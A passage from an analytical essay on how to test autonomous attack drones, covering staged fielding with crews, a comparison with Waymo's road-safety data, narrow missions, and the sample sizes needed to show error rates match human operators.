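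Staged fielding gives better evidence about real conditions. An air force could fly the drone with a crew in charge, record which vehicles it would have attacked, and investigate a sample of them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a similar test of cars, covering 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. That was enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions but not in severe ones. For the drone, the more common events would be wrong choices of target that a crew could have stopped, and these would reveal faults before anyone died.

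This still requires someone to find out what each vehicle was, which may be impossible in enemy territory. The crew's presence may also affect the results, because its decisions determine where the drone flies and what it sees next. Once the crew no longer makes those decisions, the air force could begin with a few closely investigated attacks, but it would need many more to detect a modest increase in the error rate.

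Narrow missions reduce the testing burden most. A commander who sends the drone out for one hour, in daylight, against tanks in a bounded desert area needs evidence for only one of the 24 combinations above. As in Schmitt's desert example, there may also be no civilian vehicles to mistake for tanks. The same is true of some defences at sea, where the main concern may be friendly aircraft rather than civilian vehicles.

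Limiting where and when it operates helps the drone over the road much less. Even if its commander restricts it to one stretch of road in dry weather, it still has to tell army trucks from farm trucks. Showing that it matches humans at a 2% error rate, within a margin of one percentage point, still takes about 3,100 trials each for the drone and the humans. If the farmers then bring in the harvest or the enemy covers its trucks with hay, the testers will need new trials.
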